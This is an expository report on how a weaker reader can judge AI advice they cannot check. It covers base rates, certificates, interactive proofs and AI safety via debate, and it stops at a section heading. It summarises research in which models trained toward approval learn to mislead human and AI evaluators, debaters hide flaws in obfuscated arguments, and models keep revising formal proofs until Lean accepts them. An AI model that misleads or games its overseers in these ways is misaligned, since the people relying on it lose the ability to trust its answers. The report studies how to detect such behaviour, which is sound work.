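# Telling genuine superhuman insight from impressive but empty explanations in AI advice

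## What the problem is and what counts as a check

AI systems now give people proofs, forecasts, diagnoses and plans that the recipients cannot follow or judge step by step. Some of these answers are real discoveries and others are fluent but empty, and a reader without the right training may see no difference. Probability theory, theoretical computer science, the psychology of explanation and scalable oversight (the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise systems more capable than they are) all bear on how such a reader could tell them apart. This problem is already practical. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 is correct but almost unreadable, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

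In a smaller case from April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, pasted an open problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős into ChatGPT. The problem concerns "primitive" sets of whole numbers, in which no member divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score and guessed that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow. Price did not know this history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he could say only that the reply "looked like a right solution". A wrong proof would probably have looked much the same to him. He sent the reply to a friend, an undergraduate mathematician, who alerted specialists. The proof was genuine, and Nature reported that its strategy surprised them. But Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried and failed to prove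 the same conjecture, called the raw text "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant.

### Claim, explanation and understanding

Discussions of such cases often conflate three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the explanation that comes with it gives the reason it is true, and whether the reader now understands anything. In Price's case, the claim was true, and the explanation contained the right idea but expressed it badly. People other than Price came to understand the proof later, once Lichtman and Terence Tao had rewritten it in a shorter form.

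A true claim can come with an empty or flawed explanation. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by language models, some for problems that also have a final answer. When a correct answer counted only if its proof was also valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Smaller models did worse in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of their correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's threshold for soundness. That range depends on where the threshold is set, and these models are weak by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to how often frontier models give correct answers with unsound reasoning. But they show that a correct answer is weak evidence that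 the reasoning given for it is sound.

An explanation can also look good when its answer is wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of a few dozen words. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the share of responses whose final answer followed from the written reasoning fell only from 86% to 85%. A reader checking only whether the argument was coherent would have noticed almost no difference.

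Understanding is a separate matter, and acting on a claim without it can be perfectly reasonable if there is some other good reason to trust the claim. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They grant that people should use its answers. Similarly, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, adds the diabetes drug metformin.

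The reverse error is to take a feeling of understanding as evidence of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read accessible explanations of an AI system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but then predicted its decisions poorly in new cases. Messeri and Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that whole research communities could make the same mistake, producing more while understanding less.

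Reading a proof used to settle all three questions at once. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that as long as human reading was the only way to confirm a result, people came to understand the result by checking it. When a machine does the checking, people no longer gain understanding this way. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a text that gives people no understanding should not count as a proof at all. People can take either side of this dispute about what proofs are for and still agree that the theorem is true.

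In this report, an *insight* is a claim that is true, was not known to the person advised, and holds up in cases beyond those used to produce it. The last condition excludes claims that merely happen to fit the data already in hand. The person does not need to understand the claim for it to count as an insight.

Explanations that only look like insight come in two kinds. A *confabulation* is a fluent account produced without regard to whether it is true or how the answer was reached, usually with no intent to deceive. *Pseudo-profound text* is writing that seems deep to readers but has no definite content that could be true or false. An experiment or a calculation might refute a confabulation, but pseudo-profound text makes no claim to test, so the useful response to it is to ask what would have to happen for it to be wrong.

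### Direct and indirect checks

A *direct check* means following the reasoning oneself and judging each step, as Lichtman and Tao did. It fails when the reader lacks the training or the argument is too long, and it may fail for everyone once a system is far enough ahead of humans. Manheim observes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that the usual way of grading AI systems relies on answers that human experts have judged, and that this method fails on questions the experts can't judge.

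An *indirect check* tests something other than the reasoning. Such checks can work very well in chess, where Carter notes that players trust engines whose moves they don't understand, because the engines win. Few other subjects have such clear results, but a person can still wait to see whether the adviser's predictions come true, or try the advice and measure the result. Proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person can also ask the same question in different words to see whether the answer changes, ask several models to see whether they agree, or have a second adviser argue against the first.

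All of these examine a stand-in for the claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs (a formal theorem, a script, a simulation) and the resulting verdict. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim, so a correct verdict can be about something other than the claim.

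In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Human graders found 63 of the answers technically correct, but 50 of those solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one.

A check can fail by accepting a false or empty claim (a *false pass*) or by rejecting a genuine insight (a *false rejection*). False rejections are much harder to count because people seldom re-examine rejected claims.

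### How far a pass should move belief

Suppose a claim passes a check. How likely is it now to be genuine? That depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims of that kind that are genuine before any check, and on the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often genuine claims pass than empty ones do. Bayes' rule connects them:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If one claim in 100 is genuine, and a check passes 90% of genuine claims and 10% of empty ones, then a claim that passes has only about an 8% chance of being genuine, even though the check is right nine times in ten. Of 1,000 claims, 10 are genuine and 990 are empty. The check passes 9 of the genuine claims and 99 of the empty ones, so a claim that passes is still 11 times as likely to be empty as genuine. In terms of odds, the check has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a pass raises the odds that a claim is genuine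 from 1:99 to 9:99.

A second check of the same quality multiplies the odds by 9 again and raises the probability to about 45%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it errs in the same cases, the same 99 empty claims pass again and the probability stays at 8%. Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere in between, depending on how many *correlated errors* they have, which are mistakes that several models or checkers share.

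| Situation | Genuine claims that pass, per 1,000 | Empty claims that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a passed claim is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One check | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Two checks, identical errors | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| One check, adviser trained to pass it | 9 | 594 | 1.5% |

The starting figure of 1% is not especially pessimistic. In the study by Feng and colleagues, an AI verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers. People could mark 200 of those definitely right or wrong, and 13 of the 200 (6.5%) correctly addressed the intended problem. Eight of those 13 solutions were already in the literature. If the verifier rejected no genuine answers, the base rate was just under 2% and the likelihood ratio was about 3.5. Any genuine answers among those it rejected would lower the ratio.

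Newer models and a different screen did better. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran an automated system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers. It flagged 485 answers as promising, and the team estimates that 214 of them solved the problem. On those numbers, a flag raises the probability that an answer is correct from about 6% to 44%, a likelihood ratio of at most 13. Most of the 214 are estimates based partly on assessments by language models, so the figure one would use to measure an AI judge may itself include an AI judge's errors. The exception is a batch of 420 problems from a leading computer science conference, where the system flagged 41 answers. The team counts only four of these as solutions, all of which it checked carefully and the papers' own authors confirmed (for two of them, the main idea only). The flag therefore raises the probability from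 1% to 10%. These figures are lower bounds, but they are close to those in the invented example.

Base rates are easy to overlook because only successes get publicized. Price had been giving ChatGPT Erdős problems as a pastime, and the answer that made the news was only one of the answers he got.

### When the adviser has learned to pass

The calculations so far assume that the check's error rates are fixed, but training the adviser to pass the check changes them. Such training rewards any answer that passes, so it rewards convincing wrong answers when a convincing answer is easier to produce than a correct one. In the last row of the table, 60% of empty claims pass instead of 10%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.5, and a pass raises the probability that a claim is genuine from 1% to about 1.5%.

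In some experiments, human judges have accepted more than 60% of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of tuning a model towards answers that people approve. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Tuning barely made the models more correct, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering setup, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. A likelihood ratio can never exceed one divided by the false-pass rate, so at 65% an evaluator's approval has a ratio of at most about 1.5, even if that evaluator approves every correct answer. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, but most people also read advice in a hurry.

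The same thing happens when the judge is a machine. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Among wrong answers, the share that passed rose from 65% to 91%. These figures imply that the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from about 1.5 to about 1.07, so a pass became almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

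The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true pass rate can grow without any training. When Zhou generated 16 candidate programs per problem and kept the one the judge liked best, the gap grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, and the programs hardly improved. A person who asks a chatbot the same question many times and keeps the most persuasive reply is doing a version of this.

The effect has limits. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning, and where the model was usually right the gap was small or absent, since there were few errors to disguise. Both studies also found that rewarding actual correctness largely avoided the problem, which suggests that it arises when the check rewards something other than correctness. Neither point helps much with hard questions, where the model is less likely to be right and there is no answer key. Zhou's most effective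 repair was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the candidate's, which cut false passes from 72% to about 1%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, in which case the adviser isn't needed.

Even a very strict check can reward the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* points out that if the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the file, a model will keep revising its translation of an argument until Lean accepts it. This rewards replacing the argument as much as translating it. The resulting proof is valid, but the claim it supports may have changed during the revisions.

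Three questions therefore apply to any check, whatever it tests:

- How often do empty claims pass it? Only a trial on claims already known to be false can answer this, and a high pass rate for good claims is no substitute.
- Are its errors independent of those of the other checks in use? Two models with similar training, or two readers who admire the same style, may amount to little more than one.
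- Was the adviser optimised against it? Selection counts here as well as training, and an error rate measured beforehand may no longer hold.

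## Theory: what a weaker judge can establish about a stronger adviser

Philosophers have studied how laypeople can decide which experts to believe on matters they cannot judge for themselves. Their work covers ordinary questions and fallible judges, but it offers only modest reassurance. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a weak computer questions a much stronger one whose answers may be designed to mislead. Their methods can establish with near-certainty whether an answer is correct, but only under conditions that most advice does not meet.

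### Relying on someone else's reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson's belief can be rational when it rests on an expert's reasons, even if the layperson doesn't know what those reasons are. The layperson may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and for this only has to know that the expert has carried out the long, systematic inquiry the question demands. Hardwig, for example, believed that relativity physics was correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that support it. He even held that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself, since people who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

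He also held that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because learning that an expert has evidence for the claim does not strengthen the case for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), rejects this part of the argument but keeps the point about dependence. Bayes' rule supports Almassi, because if an expert is more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false, hearing the assertion raises the odds that it is true. But Hardwig is still right that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient who asks one doctor about another lengthens the chain but still depends on a doctor at the end of it.

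Both of Hardwig's conditions are harder to meet with an AI adviser. His layperson knows roughly what qualifies a physicist to give an opinion, such as years of study and criticism from colleagues. A fluent answer from a language model gives no such assurance, since the model can write just as fluently without having investigated the question. And where almost nobody can read the argument, as with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the chain of appeals may not end with a person.

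### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of trust in experts as "blind". He imagined a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, without time to become an expert first. The novice can still use the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and each kind of evidence changes when the expert is an AI system.

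Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can assess it and *exoteric* if anyone can, and most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric. A novice can still watch how a dispute between experts goes. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman put much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. From a language model they are almost no evidence of knowledge, since it writes quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong. Even a reply to every objection is weak evidence, because a model can always generate one and the novice cannot tell whether it is any good.

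On agreement, Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Suppose that experts X and Y both accept a claim. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

[P(X accepts, if true) ÷ P(X accepts, if false)] × [P(Y accepts given that X does, if true) ÷ P(Y accepts given that X does, if false)]

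The first factor is what X's opinion is worth alone. The second is how often Y agrees when X is right, divided by how often Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y follows X 80% of the time in both cases, the second factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right but only 30% when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples the odds that X is right. Y must have some chance of noticing a mistake that X missed, but does not have to be fully independent of X. The same test applies when Y is a second AI model.

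A benchmark score or an outside audit is the nearest thing an AI system has to a credential. Goldman treats human credentials as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that the candidate has mastered methods and facts they accept. An examiner can certify an AI system in this way only on questions the examiner can mark. When a system's advice goes beyond what any examiner knows, a high score shows only that the system did well on easier questions.

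Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI advice, the company selling the system earns the fee. Training towards human approval adds another bias, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Goldman worried most about a bias that affects a whole discipline, because the other experts a novice might consult share it. AI models with similar training could also share a bias.

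Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them, even though knowing whether an expert was right seems to require expertise, because a statement that only experts can check at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can check at another (exoteric). In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can tell that the car now runs. Goldman adds that many such successes are hard to get by luck. Someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but someone who guesses which of 10,000 medicines will cure a patient is almost always wrong, so one success of the second kind is much stronger evidence.

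In one way, track records are better suited to judging AI systems than people. A tester can ask a system thousands of questions whose answers will soon be public, and then consult an exact copy of the system that did well. But the record covers only that version, and only the kinds of question whose answers a non-expert can eventually check. Much advice can never be checked this way, because nobody learns what would have happened if the person had ignored it.

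A good record can also distort how people read. Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that obscurity counts as a flaw in most writers but not in intellectual gurus because readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Readers look for an interpretation that would make a text worth the effort. They give up on an obscure text by an unknown author and blame the author, but if they trust the author, they assume the text has a worthwhile meaning and take its difficulty as a sign of depth. The effect can grow out of control as it spreads through a group because each person's admiration gives others more reason to trust the author, even if nobody has understood the text.

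An AI system that has solved famous problems has the kind of authority Sperber describes, and it can produce any amount of obscure text. Its record is a reason to take its claims about similar problems seriously, but not to assume that an unintelligible passage has a meaning.

### Certificates

Goldman's evidence is mostly about the adviser. A *certificate*, extra material that makes an answer much easier to check than to find, lets a person ignore the adviser and test the claim directly. Suppose an adviser claims that 8,051 is not prime. Checking this by trial division takes a while, but if the adviser adds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it.

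The gap between finding factors and checking them is much wider for larger numbers. RSA is a widely used encryption system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, and cryptographers measure progress in breaking it by trying to factor a set of published numbers. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software and, in September 2026, factored one of these numbers, RSA-896, which has about 270 digits. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 30 years. A laptop can confirm the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors.

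However, the certificate has to match the claim. Factoring RSA-896 does not show that anyone can factor the much larger numbers that protect real data. In November 2026, rumours spread on social media that RSA had been broken, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they were false. A person with no knowledge of cryptography could have asked for a certificate that matched the rumoured claim, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a challenge number of the size in current use.

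A check of this kind never passes a wrong answer, provided the multiplication is right. Advisers can't learn to game it, because the only way to pass is to supply real factors. It works even if the adviser is dishonest or didn't understand what it was doing. *Automation and Validation* gives optimisation and equation solving as other areas where certificates exist, and points out that a system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%.

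Most claims have no such certificate, and sometimes a claim has one while its opposite does not. For example, two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. An adviser can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, but has no comparably simple way to prove that they are not. Trying every relabelling is impractical, since even 30 points allow more than 10³² of them.

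### Interactive proofs

Questioning the adviser can take the place of a written certificate. In the 1980s Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way for a weak judge to check a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic. The theory calls the adviser a *prover* and assumes that it may be dishonest and has unlimited computing power. Each round has four steps:

1. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
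2. The judge relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The judge compares the answer with the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always work out which one the judge started from. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

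A colour-blind person could use the same method to test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. In each round, they would put the balls behind their back, either swap them or not, then show them again and ask the friend whether the balls were swapped. The judge doesn't learn how the prover knows in either case.

Genuine claims always pass this test and false ones pass about once in a million times, so the likelihood ratio is about a million. If only 1% of the claims tested were genuine, a claim that passed would have roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being false. The judge flips a new coin each round, so the errors in different rounds are independent, and no amount of training can give a cheating prover a better than even chance in any round. But this depends on the judge keeping the coin secret and shuffling properly. If the relabelling left a visible trace of the original,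 a cheating prover could pass every round.

Adi Shamir's 1990 theorem, IP = PSPACE, establishes exactly how far this method extends. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a prover can convince a judge of a true "yes" through an exchange like this one, and can almost never convince the judge of a false one. The judge has random coins and time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes. Shamir proved that these two classes are the same. PSPACE includes questions such as whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, where a complete winning strategy may be far too long to write down.

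The main idea is easiest to see in a counting problem. Suppose there are fifty on-off switches, and the prover claims that exactly N of their 2⁵⁰ settings satisfy some rule. The judge cannot try them all, so the judge rewrites the rule as a polynomial, an expression built from additions and multiplications, which equals 1 for settings that satisfy the rule and 0 for the rest. The claim is now that the polynomial's values over all the settings add up to N.

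The prover first sends a shorter polynomial, s(x), which is supposed to give the total over the other 49 switches when the first has the value x. The judge checks that s(0) + s(1) = N, then picks a random number r, usually neither 0 nor 1, and asks the prover to show that the total is s(r) when the first switch has the value r. This is the same kind of claim with one fewer switch. After fifty rounds no switches are left, and the judge can evaluate the original polynomial at a single point.

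If N is wrong, the prover cannot send the correct s(x), because its values would not add up to N. But two different polynomials of degree 10, say, can agree at no more than ten points. If the judge draws r from more than 2⁵⁰ possible values, the false polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at r, leaving the prover with another false claim to defend. This continues until the last round, when the judge's own calculation exposes the falsehood. The prover's chance of escaping detection over all fifty rounds is less than one in a trillion. Shamir's theorem needs some additional steps to keep the polynomials short, but there too a false claim at the start forces the prover to make another in nearly every possible continuation.

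The question has to be precise enough to turn into mathematics, and most questions people want advice on, such as "Should this company expand into Brazil?", are not. Even a precise question may be the wrong one. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software for aircraft that was formally proven to work, but only for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Real flights are not that regular, so the proof did not show that the software would work in practice.

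The judge also has to make no errors. If a judge gets 1% of steps wrong at random, it will make at least one mistake in a 100-step chain about 63% of the time. Repeating the steps can remove random mistakes, but it doesn't help with questions the judge consistently gets wrong, and a dishonest prover can steer the exchange towards those questions.

### Debate and the hidden flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to apply these ideas to ordinary questions. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each earns a reward only if it wins. The opponent's job is to find where a false claim breaks down, which an interactive proof does with random numbers.

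*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second then disputes a single step, a call to a library, and says that the library version in use differs from the documentation. A human can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

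Debate can greatly reduce how much of an argument the judge has to check. If an argument has about a million basic steps and each claim rests on two simpler ones, the debate can get from the main question to a single basic step in 20 moves, provided the honest debater can point to the false claim at every level. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

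The weak point of debate is its assumption of perfect play. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update* (2020), they call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number known not to be prime because quick tests can establish this without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could keep identifying the false claim as the dishonest debater divided the range further could factor RSA-2048.

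Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They worried more about physics questions, where they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments that resembled honest ones for every question they had studied. To build such an argument, the debater chooses many supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater ends up with many plausible claims, some of them false, without knowing which.

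Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and exactly one is wrong. Neither debater knows where the flaw is, so the judge can only inspect steps at random. A judge who inspects ten steps has a 1% chance of finding it.

| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Steps inspected | Chance of finding a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% |

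In an ordinary argument of 1,000 steps, one step can be false while the other 999 are true. A judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the false one 99% of the time. A sound argument always passes the same check, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01, and passing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by using polynomials, which make a false claim detectable at nearly every point the judge might pick.

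The exception, shown in the last row of the table, is a conclusion that can be wrong only if many of its supporting claims are wrong, since a small sample then has a good chance of including one of the wrong claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only conclusions whose arguments are either robust in this sense or short enough to search. They thought that many important decisions have neither kind of argument. An expert may be justified in feeling 90% sure of something because of experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, yet be unable to give an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. A judge who insists on such an argument will reject some genuine insights.

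### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. A human judge decides at the last level. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction.

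Bob can beat an obfuscated argument from Alice by admitting that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says that her answer is wrong and that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because one false claim is enough to undermine the answer. Alice can pick one claim and say that Bob's 90% is too low. She will usually be right, but she gains little because he was off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point.

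Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has 1,000 necessary steps, all correct. Bob can say that one step is wrong but he cannot tell which, so each has a 99.9% chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting them, even though Bob's verdict on her answer is completely wrong.

To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In their example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds of them do. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and at least ten of them would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. So ρ is 4, and if each study has a 1% chance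 of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, so the same 1% error rate gives the judge no useful limit on the chance that the conclusion changes.

Under the theorem, an honest Alice can secure a minimum average score against any Bob, however powerful, if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice adopts, some Bob can cap her average score roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. This cap holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability causes false rejections rather than false passes.

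Bob's effort also has to be comparable to Alice's, and this holds only if each claim breaks into a few smaller ones. The bound on his work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. A stable argument tends to need many separate pieces of evidence, which makes it harder to keep q small, although an argument can spread its evidence over several levels. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find him.

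Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of unstable arguments, since a single bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of their own paper illustrates how fragile proofs can be, because its definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

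These results concern rewards averaged over many questions. If the theorem's assumptions hold, training with the right rewards should push the debaters towards correct answers. The theorem doesn't guarantee the outcome of any one debate, so someone who has two chatbots debate a question cannot rely on it to show that the winner is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. Experiments are needed to find out how much debate helps real judges.

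### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

If people built an adviser that never made a false claim, and trusted it instead of checking its answers, it would have to leave unanswered some questions that people can answer. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves this using three strict definitions. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may reply "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Under these definitions, no system can have all three properties.

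The proof adapts the self-referential arguments that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to find limits on mathematics and computation. In its simplest version, the system A always gives the same answer to the same question, and the task is to say whether a computer program eventually stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program G that takes another program, P, as input and queries A on whether P always stops. If A answers yes, G runs P on P's own text and returns a different result from P's. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

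If A is accurate, then G always stops, because it runs P only after A has correctly answered that P always stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G always stops. But A can't give that answer. If it did, then G, when given its own text, would run itself and return a result different from its own, which is impossible. A also can't answer that G sometimes fails to stop, because that would be false. So A has to reply "don't know" to a question that people who trust it can answer.

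Trust matters here because the human proof assumes that A is accurate. Without this assumption, people have no proof that G stops, and the theorem does not rule out a system that is both accurate and human-level. If they trust A by mistake, their proof does not establish that G stops. A new system could assume that A is accurate and so give the right answer about G, but the same construction would produce another program that defeats the new system.

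The limit holds even if the system need not be perfect. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always finishes and, whenever it doesn't abstain, must give a probability within 25 percentage points of the truth. It must still always abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%. Another version gives programs a time limit. People who trust the system have a short proof that a certain program will not finish in time, but the system needs almost the whole time limit to reach the same conclusion.

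The theorem does not show that human reasoning is superior to AI in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that this was not their aim. They distinguish it from the older and much-disputed argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human insight exceeds anything a machine can do. The theorem also does not show that accurate systems have to be weak. The problems in the proof refer back to the system itself, and a system that abstained on them could still solve a vast number of others, including many that no human can. The result gives no estimate of how often a trusted and accurate adviser would have to abstain on the questions people ask. It also assumes that the adviser is accurate, so it cannot help someone find out whether that is true.

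## Experiments on readers: why empty explanations can seem deep

Most people who receive advice they cannot check read it and decide whether it makes sense to them, rather than setting up a debate or asking for a certificate. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1970s, often with deliberately empty material. Because they know the material is empty, they can measure how readily people accept it, which is rarely possible with real advice.

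### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They called him Dr. Myron L. Fox and gave him an impressive but invented biography. Armstrong (1980) describes an hour of meaningless words, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. A total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, heard the talk over three sessions. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense. The discussion did not expose the actor either, but Knight (1977) notes in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that the researchers had contrived the discussion too.

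These listeners were highly educated, though not in game theory. The study also had no sound lecture for comparison, so it could not show how much the lack of content affected the ratings. Later experiments made that comparison. One experiment with 207 students, described in an abstract in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, varied both the content of a lecture and the liveliness of its delivery. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was flat, but content made no difference to the ratings when the delivery was lively. Knight reports a similar result from a 1976 experiment by Williams and Ware. But the 207 students also did better on a 26-question test after the lively lectures, so good delivery helped them learn as well as impressing them.

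*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) showed the original video to several new groups of students. All the groups enjoyed it, as the first audiences had, but when asked directly, the students said they didn't think they had learned anything. This confirms the favourable ratings but undermines the usual interpretation of them, that a good performer can make people think they have been taught something. It doesn't show that the students recognised the lecture as nonsense, since they may have assumed it was too advanced for them.

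### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

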